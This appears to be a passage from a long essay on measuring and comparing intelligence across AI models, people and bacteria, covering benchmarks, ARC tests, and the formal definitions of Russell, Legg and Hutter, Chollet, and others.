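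The result depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the robot. A model that only has to choose "walk to the table", while other software keeps the robot upright, has a much easier task than one that sets the angle of every joint. If all the models use the same software, their ranking is still fair, but the 61 percent measures the model and the software together. The result also depends on whether the simulation pauses while the model computes its next action. The video games that Wen and colleagues used did not pause.

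If the episodes were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 51 to 70 percent. This interval accounts only for chance variation within these ten tasks, and the success rate on an eleventh could easily fall outside it. To compare the model's 61 percent with human performance, we would need people to steer the same simulated robot with the same commands and view of the scene, and they might find it surprisingly difficult.

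### Children and programs in the same arena

An earlier experiment put people and programs into the same simulated body. The Animal-AI environment is a virtual arena in which an agent has to reach food among walls, ramps and transparent barriers. Its designers adapted the tests from laboratory studies of animals, and in 2019 they held a competition for AI programs. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) then compared 30 programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10.

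The children and the programs did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were better at taking a detour, at keeping track of food that had gone out of sight, and at working out by elimination where the food must be. Both groups did badly at using tools. No animals took part, so the results don't directly show how a crow or a chimpanzee would have done.

The children also had a head start, because they had spent years among real walls and hidden objects, while the programs had mostly learned in the arena itself. This matters a great deal when judging which learns faster, but not when judging which could find the food in 2022.

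In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the arena. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better. Those models are now more than two years old. The humanoid test suggests that newer models are much better at controlling a simulated body, but its tasks are too different from the arena's to show how a current model would compare with the children.

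### Choosing the human reference

The people in these tests range from schoolchildren to some of the world's best forecasters:

| Test | Human reference | Main reason for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Hired professionals who are new to the project | Few long tasks, and few attempts at each |
| Epoch AI's research test | One published method | Only one discovery to match |
| Hurricane paths | Experts who can consult AI models | Few storms |
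| Humanoid robot | None in the success rate itself | Only ten tasks |
| Animal-AI | Children aged 6 to 10 | Unequal experience before the test |

A model can perform above one of these references and far below another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. These results are consistent with long time horizons, because METR compares models with newcomers on self-contained tasks, while an employee knows the organisation and has to satisfy colleagues as well as a checking program.

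The right people to compare a model with depend on the decision the comparison should inform. A company that might otherwise hire a freelancer should use freelancers. A company considering replacing an experienced engineer should use someone who already knows its code. In the earlier example of the fault, this change alone would turn a two-hour task into a twenty-minute one. An evaluator who picks the comparison group after seeing the model's score can nearly always find people who did worse.

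### Common errors

The most common error is to give the two sides unequal budgets. According to emptysqua.re, METR's human testers have to stop after eight hours, but METR does not count how long a model takes, within a general limit on time and tokens. This is harmless if the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do at all. If speed or money matters, the evaluator should include it in *U*, as in the example of the waiting taxi, where each second of thought subtracted points.

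In another METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had an equal budget of eight hours of active human time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The agent here is a person together with a model, like the student with a calculator. The limit on human time does not by itself ensure that the two models used the same amount of computing.

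Unmotivated people also distort comparisons, usually in the machine's favour. In a test of accuracy, careless answers, such as those of a bored child ticking boxes at random, lower the human average. In METR's tests, a person who takes two hours over a one-hour task makes it count as longer, which lengthens the time horizon of every model that can do it. METR paid its testers extra for speed or success, which probably helps, but a bonus cannot make people care about a task as much as a forecaster cares about an approaching hurricane.

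An average success rate can hide tasks at which a system always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. But METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Two models that on average solve half of their tasks in a single attempt can score very differently when someone runs them three times and keeps any answer that works. If a model has an even chance at every task, at least one of the three attempts will succeed 87.5 percent of the time. If it always solves the easiest third of tasks, has an even chance at the middle third and never solves the hardest third, it will solve 62.5 percent overall. More attempts would never bring the second model above two thirds, but a person with abilities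 it lacks might solve the remaining tasks on the first try.

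## Combining many tasks into one scale

To call one system more intelligent than another overall, we have to compare them across tasks that may have little in common. The scores below are invented, and an expert would get 1 on each task.

| System | Chess | Translation | Planning a journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Child | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

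We can compare any two of these systems on a single task. The chess program is better than the adult at chess and worse at translation. We can also compare two systems across all the tasks if one *dominates* the other, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The adult dominates the child, so we can call the adult more intelligent at these tasks without deciding which task matters most.

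Neither the adult nor the chess program dominates the other. To rank them, we need a *weighted average*, which multiplies each score by the task's importance and adds the results. If the three tasks count equally, the adult gets 0.6 and the chess program 0.33. The chess program comes first if chess counts for more than 60 percent and the other two tasks share the rest equally.

Russell's definition is enough to compare two systems on one task, and to establish dominance by repeating that comparison for every task on a list. But it doesn't include weights for combining the tasks into one score. The weights in Russell and Subramanian's V(*f*, **E**) are probabilities, which suit a traveller who faces a taxi strike one day in ten. We can't use them to decide how much chess should count relative to translation in general, because a grandmaster and a translator encounter these tasks at very different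 rates.

Dominance needs no weights, but adding a single task can end it. If the child speaks Welsh and the adult doesn't, the adult no longer dominates once speaking Welsh is on the list.

### A bacterium and a language model

*E. coli* scores about 0.1 to 0.3 at climbing a chemical gradient, on a scale where an ideal cell scores 1. A language model may have a time horizon of several hours. Both figures measure success at a task, as Russell's definition requires, but neither can be converted into the other. The bacterium does better in the intestine, where the model has no body, and the model does better at programming because the bacterium cannot receive the instructions.

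We could try to make the comparison fairer by connecting the model to a microscopic swimmer, sending it the sensor readings and letting it choose between running and tumbling. The bacterium's rule is simple, so a fast enough model could probably apply it at least as well. The model would then dominate *E. coli*, matching it at this task and beating it at programming. But *E. coli* also feeds itself and builds copies of itself, and the model would no longer dominate if we included these tasks. Legg and Hutter remark in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

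Russell's definition applies to both a bacterium and a language model, but it doesn't rank them until someone chooses the tasks and, if neither does better on all of them, the weights. Most people would choose tasks on which the language model nearly always does better. That choice is reasonable, since people mostly want to know about abilities they can use, but it is partly why the bacterium ranks low on the resulting scale.

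### No free lunch

Counting every possible problem equally would avoid the choice, but the resulting scale could not rank anything. This follows from a *no-free-lunch theorem* that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. The theorem concerns methods that look for the best value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Averaged evenly over all possible functions, every method that never repeats an input does equally well, including choosing inputs at random.

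A small prediction problem shows why. An agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. Each opening pair can be followed by either 0 or 1, so a sequence that starts with 00 may be 000 or 001. Any prediction rule, such as repeating the last digit or always predicting a change, is therefore right for four of the eight sequences.

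Now suppose that 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six sequences 1/12 each. The rule that repeats the last digit is right for 000, 111, 011 and 100, so it succeeds with probability 2/3. The rule that predicts a change succeeds with probability 1/3. The first rule is now better because some sequences count more.

Most of the functions covered by the no-free-lunch theorem have no pattern, whereas glucose gradients, taxis and grammar have patterns that an agent can learn, so the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence. Bruce Edmonds has used it to argue against a universal measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, which gives some environments more weight than others. They are right, but their ranking therefore depends on the weights they chose.

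### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that works for any agent, whatever its body or senses. They collected definitions by psychologists and summarized their common features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Russell's definition, but it makes breadth part of intelligence.

To turn it into a formula, they describe an agent, π, that takes turns with an environment, μ. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions, because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand a goal explained in words. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins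 are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Since the environment includes the rule for rewards, μ is what earlier sections called a task.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect. Legg and Hutter point out that the length of the test can change the ranking. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns as it explores and 1.0 per turn after that. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a test length, they admit only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

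The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate, including those with random events. K(μ) is the *complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

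Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58, but intelligence tests count only 10 as correct. With the weights in Υ, an agent that expects simple patterns is right more often on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A detailed simulation of a city would be complex but very easy if the agent got the full reward whatever it did.

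Even without exact scores, Legg and Hutter can rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, succeeds in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A program that also remembers the last two turns ranks higher, because it can learn, for example, that an environment gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody knows where people would rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human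 brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, mainly because K is uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. If we find a 500-bit description, the complexity is at most 500 bits, but we usually can't prove that no 400-bit description exists. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

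### The choice of reference machine

Complexity also depends on the reference machine. Drawing a circle takes a shorter program in a language with a built-in circle command than in one without it. The choice of machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one machine X has a complexity of 3 bits and Y of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine the complexities, and so the weights, are swapped.

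| Agent | Score in X | Score in Y | Υ if X is simpler | Υ if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

If X is simpler, B's total is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.091, and A scores higher. If Y is simpler, B's total is about four times A's, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They noted that complexity measured on two machines differs by at most the length of the program that one needs to imitate the other. This difference is negligible for a long text but can be large for the weights, since 20 bits change a weight by a factor of about a million. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they had no proof.

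In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a badly chosen machine can greatly change agents' scores. They took AIXI as designed for one machine and scored it with another that gives nearly all the weight, say 99.9 percent, to a single environment. In that environment, the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI therefore scores less than 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores more than 0.999. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. They call the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

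Leike and Hutter describe these machines as unnatural. We could require a reference machine that an ordinary computer can imitate with a short program, but someone would then have to choose the ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to single out a natural machine using mathematics alone has failed. Their result matters less when one agent is much more capable than the other, since a good learning program would probably beat a random one on any machine that resembles a real programming language. It matters more for agents like A and B, which have different strengths.

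Comparing agents by dominance doesn't avoid this problem, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives full reward for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse, so the adult dominated the child only because the list of tasks was short.

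Legg and Hutter say that their measure does not depend on subjective criteria. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, give universal intelligence as an example of a definition presented as purely technical while its values go unexamined. They argue that "intelligence", like "health", carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable. The formula supports their argument because it gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. An environment with people in it, such as one where the task is to look after a sick child, presumably takes a very long program, so it has a tiny weight compared with a guessing game. Someone could think that caring for the child should count more without making a mathematical mistake.

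### From human level to the theoretical limit

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter also co-wrote, uses universal intelligence as a continuum without trying to calculate anyone's position on it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is roughly at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is far above that, and AIXI is at the top.

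Genewein and colleagues set the standard for ASI using a hypothetical large organisation, in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks, and perhaps do so ten times faster. The technology is fixed at 2010 because people can do more with better tools. Otherwise, they could match an ASI by building one and asking it for the answer.

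Genewein and colleagues do not give current models a score. They observe that AI models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough, so the first AGI will be far better than people at many things. They also concede that the set of all computable tasks may be too broad. An evaluator could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Limiting the set would also make the scale depend openly on what people care about, which is probably what most of its readers want.

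### Stitching benchmarks together

Most published comparisons use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Developers rarely run all their models on the same ones, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability *C* and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

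score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *C* and *D* are equal. The slope determines how quickly scores improve as models become more capable. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit the actual results. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

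The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high setting, has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 17 percent and GPT-5 93 percent on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons well.

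Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date and reports in different units. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

Every result counts equally when the computer fits the curve, so benchmarks with results for many models influence the scale more than those with results for few, although nobody chooses these weights directly. If developers mostly publish results for mathematics and programming, the scale will mostly measure those skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of programming tasks and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A programmer and someone who needs a model to interpret photographs might therefore do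 well to ignore the overall ranking.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and explicitly gives each a weight of 10 percent.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
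|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The scores show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A person with this combination would probably have severe brain damage. The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so we can infer little from them about the models of late 2026.

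Only a system with full marks in all ten abilities gets 100 percent. The definition of AGI is therefore a comparison by dominance: the system must be at least as good as the adult at everything on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because they don't meet this requirement. Below 100 percent, the total is an ordinary weighted average, so strength in mathematics can make up for a complete lack of memory.

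Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should not allow this kind of compensation. He applied other averages to the same profiles. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 only 16 percent, and the stricter harmonic mean gives it 0. Fourati prefers a measure that averages over the whole range of rules from lenient to strict. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

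GPT-5's score of 16 percent depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. If any of the ten scores is zero, the geometric mean is also zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of a full score. If he had used 1 percent instead, GPT-5 would have got about 40 percent. The strict rules are also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 percent, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 54 percent.

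Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score on it, 24 percent, is close to the scores of about 18 and 10 percent that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated tests need not mean the same thing. The best average depends on how the abilities work together in practice. An assistant that has to remember a client for years is nearly useless without long-term memory, however good its mathematics, but someone who wants a single page translated may not care whether the assistant remembers anything afterwards.

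### The psychologists' *g* factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a common factor, *g*, explains these correlations. The single combination of test scores that best captures the differences between people typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in their scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

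The *g* factor describes how people differ, while Russell's definition describes what an agent can do. Suppose three students score 10, 20 and 30 in mathematics, and each student gets the same score in French. A single factor explains all the differences between them. If each student then gains 60 points in both subjects, the factor still explains all the differences, although all three have become far better at both. Researchers also could not find a *g* factor by studying only one student, but they could apply Russell's definition to that student.

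Psychologists also use the word "intelligence" for the mental abilities that nearly all people share, such as learning a language or recognising objects. Russell's definition is closer to this sense than to the one IQ tests measure. Confusing the two leads people to imagine a superintelligent machine as a person with an IQ of 1,000. An IQ score only shows where someone stands among other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In a population of eight billion, we would expect about one person to score above 195. A score of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average and would be meaningless in any group of people.

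A strong *g* factor also doesn't prove that a single ability causes people's success on all the tests. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. In that case *g* would still summarise the scores without causing them, as a price index summarises prices.

Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models by treating models as people and benchmarks as mental tests. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. On four of these benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering became common. By the psychologists' standard, models may have become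 less general while getting better at nearly everything. But the last group had only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The figure for all 19 models is high partly because newer models usually do better than older ones on every test, so their scores rise together.

These correlations help to explain why an index like Epoch's can work even though its weights depend partly on which benchmarks people happen to run. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, most sensible weights produce a similar ranking. The weights will matter more if the models' strengths diverge, as Krakauer's figures suggest they do. No such correlations are available for comparing *E. coli* with a language model, because no group of systems has taken both the bacterium's test and the model's.

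## Checking whether success shows intelligence

A student who has seen an exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, so her marks are a poor guide to how she would do on another paper. Several philosophers and AI researchers think machines' high scores can mislead in much the same way. Most of their arguments suggest a check that an evaluator can run, though some may also be excuses for denying machines credit.

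### A machine with every answer stored

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations without thinking. Its memory contains every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and types the next line. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo summarises the argument in *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022): this machine would behave exactly like a person but would clearly not be intelligent, so definitions in terms of behaviour must be wrong.

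The argument applies directly to Russell's definition. The agent function *f* is a complete list of responses, and V depends only on *f* and the task. A machine that stored a brilliant person's *f*, and could find each entry quickly enough, would score the same as that person.

No real machine could store a table of replies for every possible long conversation. Suppose that at each turn a person can say any of a thousand sensible things. After thirty turns there are 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that replies sensibly throughout a long conversation must therefore work out most of its replies from a much smaller store of information, which is at least part of what people mean by thinking. Bounded optimality excludes the table because it compares only programs that a real machine can run.

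Block largely accepted that the laws of nature rule the machine out, but he was asking what we should say about it if it did exist. Coelho Mollo answers that he treats behaviour as a working guide to intelligence in real systems, and that such a guide may fail in contrived cases. Russell can't answer this way because he offers a definition, so he would have to call the table intelligent. It is hard to see why he should credit whoever wrote all the replies instead of the table, since he refused to deny *E. coli* credit for behaviour that evolution had built into it.

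Small tables of this kind exist. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a program that stores a good move for each never loses. An evaluator can therefore start by comparing the number of situations a task might present with the size of the system's memory. If there are vastly more situations than the memory could hold, and the evaluator tests the system on a random sample chosen after the developers have finished, a complete table cannot explain a high score.

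### Skill bought with data

A table that lists good actions for only some situations might still explain a system's success. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a program that stores the situations it has seen, with a good action for each, and treats a new situation like the most similar one in its memory. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game. Chollet concludes that developers can raise a program's skill, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on more data, without making it any better at dealing with something new.

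One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. A person who plays at that level must have learned the game in a few years and could probably learn another, so we are used to treating skill as a sign of a more general ability. Chollet argues that we can't assume a machine's skill is a sign of the same ability.

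He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight for the tasks that people value. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives in training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when we put together the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training examples.

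That simplest program can easily fail on later examples. Suppose the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "no" and 0.15 with the label "yes". The rule "yes if above zero" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "yes", the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and gives the label of the nearer one gets it right.

The table below uses invented numbers for three systems that all end up with a skill of 1.

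| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expert from the start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expert may be the most useful of the three because it needs hardly any training. But its knowledge lowers its result in two ways, by raising the denominator and by leaving it very little to work out.

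### The ARC tests

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only simple counting and geometry, and knowledge that people are thought to have from birth, such as that objects persist. In the first public competition in 2020, the best program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

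ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that tries everything scores badly. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

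By November they had almost nothing left to gain. The figures below come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
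| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its reasoning between moves. With that software and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, which by the test's measure means it learned the games more efficiently than people did.

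That measure counts moves in the game but not the cost of thinking. The 99.9 percent run cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. If the score counted money, people would probably still win. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

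The measure also leaves out what a model learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula includes in its denominator. A score of 100 percent shows that a system picks up new games of this kind quickly, but not how much training it needed to reach that speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that a test built on one class of puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

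### Is Chollet's view a rival to Russell's?

Chollet writes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Russell's definition can accommodate this exception. Let each environment in **E** be a game the agent has never seen, and let *U* be higher the fewer moves the agent needs to win. V then measures how quickly the agent learns new games, and a program that can only play chess scores very badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. So for testing, Chollet's view is a special case of Russell's in which the task is to learn new tasks.

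Chollet's formula is a real rival because it depends on what a system contains as well as on what it does. One card player might learn a game in ten hands, while another who has known it for years pretends to need ten hands to learn it. If they play every hand identically, they have the same V. Chollet would give the second player a lower score because he knew most of the solution from the start. Chollet agrees with Block that it matters how a system succeeds.

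Which measure to use depends on what the system is for. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when all we want from the system is the task, and he does not present his own definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently shows intelligence, but doubts that this is all we ordinarily mean by the word. For example, an elderly doctor who now learns slowly may still diagnose brilliantly, and most of her patients would call that intelligence.

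### Adapting without enough knowledge

The computer scientist Pei Wang ties intelligence even less closely to success. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines it as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited speed and memory, faces time pressure, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that sorts lists perfectly has no intelligence by this definition, because it follows a fixed procedure that always works. Adaptation counts even when it fails, provided the system has made proper use of its past experience, because the future may not resemble the past.

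Wang thinks Russell's bounded optimality moves in the right direction, but objects that an intelligent system has to assemble a new way of solving each problem as it arises, not just select a program from a given set. This objection seems weaker than Wang suggests, because the set in Russell and Subramanian's definition contains every program the machine can run, including programs that assemble new solutions as they go.

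Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with much of Wang's definition but want task success to count for more. They point to bees, which navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light on cloudy days and a record of their own speed and direction. A bee hardly ever lacks the information it needs to find its way, but they would still call it intelligent, as a "Resilient Expert". They also describe a "Fragile Genius", a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They add that most people are fragile in this way, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without our culture and technology.

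Wang could reply that no fixed procedure produces a great symphony, so the composer constantly adapts in his music even if he cannot adapt in his kitchen. The bee is a better counterexample, at least for people who intuitively consider it intelligent. It does well because it has several good methods in reserve, and it seems odd to require that an intelligent system have too few of them.

An evaluator can test for adaptation by changing the task partway through. Suppose a delivery robot with a fixed route planner scores 0.9 a day, and another that learns its routes scores 0.7. Then the city closes several streets. The first robot drops to 0.3 and stays there, while the second drops to 0.4 for a day and then returns to 0.7. If the closure comes on the last day of a sixty-day test, the fixed planner averages 0.89 and the learner 0.70. If it comes after thirty days, the learner still averages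 0.70, but the fixed planner averages only 0.60. How much adapting raises V depends on the changes in the test, so the test should include changes about as often as they happen in the city.

### Intelligence, cognition and rationality

Like Russell, Coelho Mollo judges systems by their behaviour, but he doesn't think success at one task is enough to show intelligence. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. General behaviour is appropriate in many different circumstances. Flexible behaviour changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain, and adaptive behaviour changes in the light of experience. The example of the two robots shows why it helps to test flexibility and adaptivity separately. The score on the first day after the closure measures flexibility, and the recovery on the following days measures adaptivity.

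He places intelligence between cognition and rationality. By *cognition* he means internal processes, such as those behind perception and memory. Bacteria and plants may turn out to have it. *Rationality*, as economists and biologists use the word, is how close behaviour comes to the best possible. Deep Blue chose its chess moves rationally but was not intelligent, because it could do nothing but play chess. By this classification, Russell's definition measures rationality.

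Coelho Mollo also wants a threshold, though a vague one, below which a system has no intelligence at all. He argues that calling bacteria slightly intelligent adds little to calling them cognitive. This is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but it applies less to a score. A score showing that *E. coli* climbs a gradient at 0.1 to 0.3 of an ideal cell's speed gives information that the word "cognitive" does not, whether or not the bacterium meets the threshold.

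### Competence without understanding

None of these accounts requires a system to feel anything. Russell thinks that competence is what matters. In *Human Compatible*, he asks readers to imagine predicting from a program's code that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race. Learning that the program would also be conscious would give them no reason to change their prediction, because they based it on the code.

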